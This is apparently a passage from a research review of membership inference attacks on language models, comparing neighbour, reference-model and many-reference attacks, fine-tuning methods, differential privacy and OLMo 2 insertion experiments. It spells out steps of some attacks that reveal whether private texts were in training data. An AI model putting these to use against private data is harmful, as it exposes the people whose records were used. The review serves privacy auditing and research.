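Differentially private training limits how much any single text can change the model, typically by capping each text's contribution to an update and adding random noise. A smaller value of the parameter epsilon (ε) means a stricter limit. When Mattern and colleagues trained the news model this way, the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 8.29% to 1.52% at ε = 10 and 1.29% at ε = 5, compared with the 1% that random flagging would catch.

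This is good evidence that the defence stops the neighbour attack, but weaker evidence that it stops others. In its simplest form, the mathematical guarantee caps the true positive rate at e^ε times the false positive rate. For ε = 5 that is a factor of about 148, so at a 1% false positive rate the cap is above 100% and sets no limit. The evidence for protection is therefore mostly experimental, and a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Fu and colleagues tested LLaMA trained on AG News with a looser ε of 15. The neighbour attack was close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.542, while their own attack still reached 0.766.

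### The likeness to DetectGPT

A few months before the neighbour attack appeared, *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used almost the same calculation to tell whether a particular model had written a text. It rewrites parts of the text with T5, another model that fills in gaps, and subtracts the rewrites' average log probability from the original's. A large drop suggests that the model being tested wrote the original. On news articles, the method averaged an AUC of 0.97 across five models.

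Mitchell and colleagues explain this in terms of curvature. Text that a model generates tends to sit near a local peak of the model's probability, so almost any small change makes it less likely. Fu and colleagues explain the neighbour attack in the same way, but with memorised texts at the peaks. However, a peak alone doesn't show whether the model memorised a text or would have written something like it anyway.

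Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* that detecting machine-generated text and inferring membership share the same best possible test, which compares a text's probability under the model with its probability in human writing. The proof assumes a model with unlimited capacity that fits its training data perfectly, so it applies only loosely to real models. They also ranked 15 methods on each task and found a correlation of 0.66 between the two rankings.

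Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) later showed in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* that this overlap can badly mislead an evaluation. They attacked GPT-Neo using Wikipedia text. When they replaced the human-written non-members with text from LLaMA 3.1, the loss attack's AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.20, so the attack usually rated the machine-written text as more likely to be training data than the real members. They didn't test the neighbour attack, but its similarity to DetectGPT suggests it would have the same problem.

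### Later variants

Galli, Melis and Cucinotta (2024), in *Noisy Neighbors*, make neighbours by adding random noise to the text's embeddings instead of replacing words. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, ten noisy neighbours gave an AUC of 0.727, compared with 0.753 for calibration with ten specially trained models. The method needs access to the model's embedding layer, so it suits an auditor better than an outside attacker. Galli and colleagues left the word-replacement attack out of their comparison and reported difficulty replicating some of the 2023 results, possibly because of how they generated substitute words.

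*FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) extends the idea to models that also take images, audio or video. The method makes 24 altered copies of each item's text, leaves the image or recording unchanged, and trains a classifier on the resulting differences in loss and meaning. For image models, the AUC was at least 0.96 when the classifier was trained and tested on the same model, but fell as low as 0.66 when it was tested on a different one. The classifier learns by comparing a model fine-tuned on a benchmark with one that wasn't, so it may partly detect familiarity with the benchmark's format. The method also requires training, a drawback the 2023 attack didn't have.

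It is still unclear how close a neighbour should be to the original text. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* that if a model has memorised an example, very close neighbours may also have unusually low losses, which makes the memorisation harder to detect. In their tests on image classifiers, moderately altered images worked better than near-copies. Neighbours that differ from a text by one word could have the same problem, but changing more words makes the comparison less fair, which may be why changing more words didn't help on GPT-2.

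Rita and colleagues' best version caught 85.0% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate on CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, compared with 97.0% for the many-reference attack. Both figures are for images that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled to encourage memorisation. Their method also used a saved copy of the model from early in training, which outsiders rarely have. With differentially private training, the rates fell to 2.5% for their method and 12.2% for the many-reference attack. They leave tests on language models to future work.

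## How much leaks in fine-tuning and in pretraining

ClinicalBERT and the fine-tuned GPT-2 models were trained on fairly small, specialised collections. Large language models are pretrained on billions or trillions of words, usually with about one pass over each text. Attacks that work well after fine-tuning do little better than guessing on texts from pretraining, and researchers have spent several years working out whether this is because the models leak little or because the attacks are too weak.

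### Fine-tuning different parts of GPT-2

Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, asked whether leakage depends on which parameters the fine-tuning changes. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, the Penn Treebank (a standard text collection) and Enron emails, using three methods:

- Full fine-tuning updates every parameter.
- Head-only tuning updates just the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into word probabilities.
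- Adapter tuning freezes the original model and trains small modules inserted into it. They tried two sizes.

Mireshghallah and her coauthors measured leakage with the reference-model attack, using GPT-2 before fine-tuning as the reference and allowing a 10% false positive rate. They also planted 50 copies of the phrase "the secret number is 940955" in the training data, then ranked all six-digit numbers by the probability the model assigned them. Exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(the secret's rank), so it is about 20 if the secret ranks first and 1 if it ranks halfway down.

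| Method | Parameters trained (millions) | Members caught, Wikipedia | Exposure, range over three collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 124.4 | 19.2% | 1.3–7.0 |
| Head-only | 38.6 | 81.6% | 10.8–12.0 |
| Larger adapters | 7.1 | 16.8% | 2.0–14.5 |
| Smaller adapters | 0.9 | 15.2% | 0.4–4.5 |

The attack figures compare models with similar perplexity on new text, so better learning of the subject doesn't explain why head-only tuning leaked more. The paper describes the attack results and the planted secret's exposure as consistent, but exposure was higher with the larger adapters than with head-only tuning on two of the three collections. No model came close to an exposure of 20. At 10.8, the secret ranks roughly 570th out of a million, which is a clear trace but not enough to recover the number.

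It is unclear why head-only tuning is so vulnerable to the attack. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest the reason is that it trains many parameters right next to the output. However, when they trained only one of GPT-2's 12 blocks (its main layers), the attack identified 21.3% of members with the block nearest the output and 22.2% with the one furthest away, so position alone doesn't explain much. Head-only tuning also learns slowly, so comparing models at the same perplexity may mean comparing a head trained on each text many times with a full model trained on it only a few times.

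The training curves may matter more in practice. For all the fine-tuning methods, perplexity on new text stayed flat for a long stretch while the attack identified more and more of the training examples. A developer who watches only for overfitting would see nothing wrong during this stretch, so Mireshghallah and colleagues recommend stopping earlier if privacy matters.

### Membership and copying can disagree

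Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, object that membership attacks miss a lot of memorised text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, generated 1,000 samples from each model and ran a plagiarism detector on them. The fully fine-tuned models copied the most. When each training text appeared 20 times, the detector found paraphrased training text in more than half the samples. Models with only the head tuned copied almost nothing, as did those tuned with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to its attention layers.

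This reverses the 2022 ranking, but even if the attack misses memorised text, that doesn't explain why it detected so much more under head-only tuning. The two studies also tested different things. Wang and Li's "head-only" method trains the last two transformer layers as well as the head, and they didn't match the models on perplexity. More importantly, a model can assign slightly higher probability to its training texts, which is enough for a membership attack, without reproducing them. Head-only tuning might therefore make membership easier to detect and still be fairly good at preventing copying.

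A newer attack suggests that the earlier ones greatly underestimated how much full fine-tuning leaks. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at the words that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. Their reasoning is that both models do well on easy words, whether or not the text was in the training data. The attack works like this:

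1. Find every position where the target model's top guess is wrong.
2. At each one, subtract the reference model's log probability for the correct word from the target's.
3. Add up the increases (P) and, separately, the sizes of the decreases (N).
4. Call the text a member if P / N is above a threshold.

For example, if the changes at four such positions are +0.9, +0.4, +0.1 and −0.2, the score is 1.4 / 0.2 = 7. Changes of +0.5, +0.3, −0.6 and −0.4 give a score of 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8, which is more typical of a non-member.

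The attack uses the model before fine-tuning as its reference. In Ilić and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, it identified 66.3% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 17.5% for Fu and colleagues' self-prompting attack. On AG News it identified 39.4%. The neighbour attack's 8.29% came from a different sample of AG News, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Ilić and colleagues used the version of each model with the lowest loss on held-out text, so their results again show that a model can leak heavily before it overfits.

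LoRA leaked less than full fine-tuning, as Wang and Li also found. On GPT-2 trained on news articles from the XSum collection, the share of members caught fell from 82.6% with full fine-tuning to 1.5% with LoRA. The protection was weaker on the larger, 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, where the share fell from 99.0% to 17.6%, and on AG News the attack still caught 46.7% of members with LoRA.

### Near-random results on pretraining data

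Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, a paper Mireshghallah co-wrote, tried five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a large public collection called the Pile. The Pile comes with a training set and a test set, which supplied the members and non-members. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the AUCs on the whole Pile were:

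| Attack | AUC |
|---|---|
| Loss | 0.513 |
| Neighbours | 0.511 |
| Loss divided by the text's compressed file size | 0.515 |
| Loss on the least likely words only | 0.521 |
| Reference model | 0.558 |

The attack using a reference model did best, but Duan and colleagues had to pick that model by trial and error, and most of the other candidates did poorly. When developers collect data from the same web, it is hard to find a similar model that hasn't trained on many of the same texts.

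Mireshghallah and her coauthors give two main reasons for the low scores. The first is that the models train on a huge amount of data and make roughly one pass over it. Attacks on copies of Pythia saved at different points in training improved quickly early on, then got gradually worse as the models saw more data. On another family of models, trained for different numbers of passes, the attacks improved steadily with each extra pass.

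Overlap between texts is the other reason. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member also appeared in the training data, so much of a "non-member" can be text the model has seen. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with an overlap of at most 20%, the loss attack's AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the filter picks unusual non-members, which are easier to tell apart from members for other reasons. Overlap also can't explain the differences between sources, since GitHub code had the highest overlap, 76.9%, but was the easiest to attack, with AUCs of up to 0.69 on the largest model.

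### What near-copies mean for the neighbour attack

Duan and colleagues also scored edited copies of members, in which they had replaced 5% of the words with plausible substitutes using the neighbour attack's method. At a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members, the loss attack flagged only 2.5% of the edited arXiv papers and 2.3% of the edited Wikipedia articles. Replacing a single token with a random one almost always kept the reference-model attack from flagging the text.

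The definition of a member is a problem for privacy. An edited copy of a hospital note reveals nearly everything the original does, but the attack classifies it as new text. A tester who has only a paraphrase of a leaked note could easily conclude that the model was never trained on the note.

It also helps explain why neighbours do badly here. If an edited member looks less like training data than a text the model never saw, the edit probably raised the loss by more than training had lowered it. Most of the gap in loss between a text and its neighbours would then come from slightly awkward substitutions, which widen the gap for non-members too. The effect of training is large enough to detect after several passes of fine-tuning, but mostly not after one pass over the Pile.

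### When the test measures dates instead

Other researchers had reported AUCs of 0.7 or more on pretrained models, usually with texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and texts from after it as non-members. Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect of this date gap by replacing their Wikipedia non-members with articles from August 2023 onwards. The model and attacks stayed the same, but on the largest model the reference attack's AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.796 and the neighbour attack's from 0.520 to 0.626.

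In *SoK*, a survey of this literature, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) checked for such distribution shift by training a classifier to separate members from non-members using only the words in each text, with no access to the language model. On six datasets that more than ten papers had relied on, this classifier often beat the published attacks. High attack scores on those datasets are therefore very weak evidence that the models memorised anything.

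Duan and colleagues' benchmark has a milder version of the flaw. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CheckMIABench* that word counts alone can separate members from non-members in some of its splits, with an AUC of up to 0.86, because filtering non-members for overlap made them different from members. This casts more doubt on the benchmark's higher scores than on its near-random ones, since such a difference usually helps an attack, though it can also lower the score. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing texts from before and after a fixed point in Pythia's shuffled training data. None of the six attacks they tried was significantly better than guessing, but they didn't include attacks that use neighbours or a reference model.

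Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMO-DETECT*, tested membership inference attacks on OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched members and non-members on wording, and on date and quality where possible. The average AUC was 0.59 for the neighbour attack (0.55 on pretraining data) and 0.68 for the best attack.

### Whether stronger attacks would succeed

All of these attacks take little compute, so they could be failing because they are weak. In the talk slides *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, Mireshghallah calls an attack's success rate a measure of leakage but warns that an unsuccessful attack "does not mean lack of leakage". Mireshghallah also describes membership inference as measuring an upper bound on leakage. That makes sense for a perfect attack, because anyone who can recover a training text from a model can also tell that the model trained on it. A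 real attack can miss leakage, so in a fair test its score is closer to a lower bound.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, again including Mireshghallah, tested this with the many-reference attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, each on a random half of a pool of web text, so about half the models had trained on any given text. The attacker can then check whether the target's loss on a text is closer to that of the models trained on it or that of the others, instead of relying on one model's estimate of the text's difficulty. Each attack used 128 reference models, and doubling that number made almost no difference.

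The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and were trained for one pass over an amount of data suited to their size. The highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the lowest was 0.547, for one with 489 million. Since 0.699 is well above guessing, weak attacks were part of the problem. But even an attack that takes more resources than any outsider has was unreliable. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely to be members for one model, 287 were non-members.

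More passes over the data made the models easier to attack. Attacks on a model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, for the same total amount of training. However, the second pass did not clearly help the attack at low false positive rates, which matter most for privacy. Attacks also worked without repeated data. They reached an AUC of 0.753 on a model with 140 million parameters after a single pass over about 1 million texts, far fewer than the 7 million that suited its size.

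Hayes and colleagues also tried to extract the 713 real members among those top 1,000 texts. They estimated that producing even the easiest one with 90% confidence would take more than 230,000 attempts. As with head-only tuning, the model's probabilities can reveal that it trained on a text even when it is very unlikely to generate that text.

They describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks can achieve. This is too strong in general, because an attack that used the same probabilities better could beat the many-reference attack. The results may also overstate the risk for current models, which usually train on far more text per parameter.

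### A coin-flip experiment on OLMo 2

The most direct evidence comes from *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026). They reran mid-training, the 50-billion-token stage after the main pretraining, for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty for the model, then randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training data and left the other out.

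The Allen Institute had already released a model from the same stage, trained on the same data in the same order but without the inserted documents. It is a nearly ideal reference model because it shows what the target would have been like without those documents, but no real attacker would have such a model.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs of new documents, each inserted once:

| Reference model | AUC | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
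|---|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | 0.519 | not reported |
| OLMo 2 before mid-training | 0.603 | 87 |
| Official run with the data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Twin | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the twin, the attack caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. If one document in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents it flagged would be non-members. A score that accounts for the noise in each document's result raised the share of members caught to 8.8%. The attack did better in some cases, catching 52.0% of short posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites when the threshold came from similar posts.

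The last column of the table is for a different test, of whether the model trained on a whole collection. The tester compares each inserted document with its held-out partner and averages the differences. Training on a document raised its average log probability per token by 0.0221 more than its partner's, with a standard deviation of 0.0309 between pairs. Averaging over 13 pairs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.0086, well below the 0.0221 difference. That is enough to detect the training 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

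In the later slides *Membership Inference Attacks and Contextual Integrity for Language*, Mireshghallah explains the near-random results on Pythia partly by saying that data seen only once doesn't leave a strong imprint. The OLMo 2 results support this for single documents, though the imprint is easy to measure across many documents.

Repetition makes single documents detectable too. For arXiv papers, the attack identified 6% of members after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The figures for two or more exposures are rough, because each is based on only about 100 pairs. They help explain the gap between fine-tuning and pretraining, since fine-tuning often involves several passes over the same texts.

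### Unseen texts gain too

Banaei and colleagues also found that documents they had never inserted became more likely. Unseen arXiv papers gained 0.0421 per token compared with the twin, because the target had trained on other arXiv papers. Training on a particular paper added only 0.0232, so the model had mostly become better at arXiv papers in general.

Mireshghallah's slides exclude this general gain from their definition of leakage. Learning that Alice, a patient in a clinical trial, has cancer is a leak, but learning from the trial that smoking causes cancer isn't a leak about her, because other models trained on similar data would show the same thing.

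A reference model alone doesn't make this distinction, as Chen and colleagues' objection about hospital language suggested, so the tester also needs non-members from the same field. Without them, the errors can be severe, and adding more documents doesn't help. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with non-members from Stack Exchange, the test falsely indicated that the model had trained on the papers more than 99.9% of the time.
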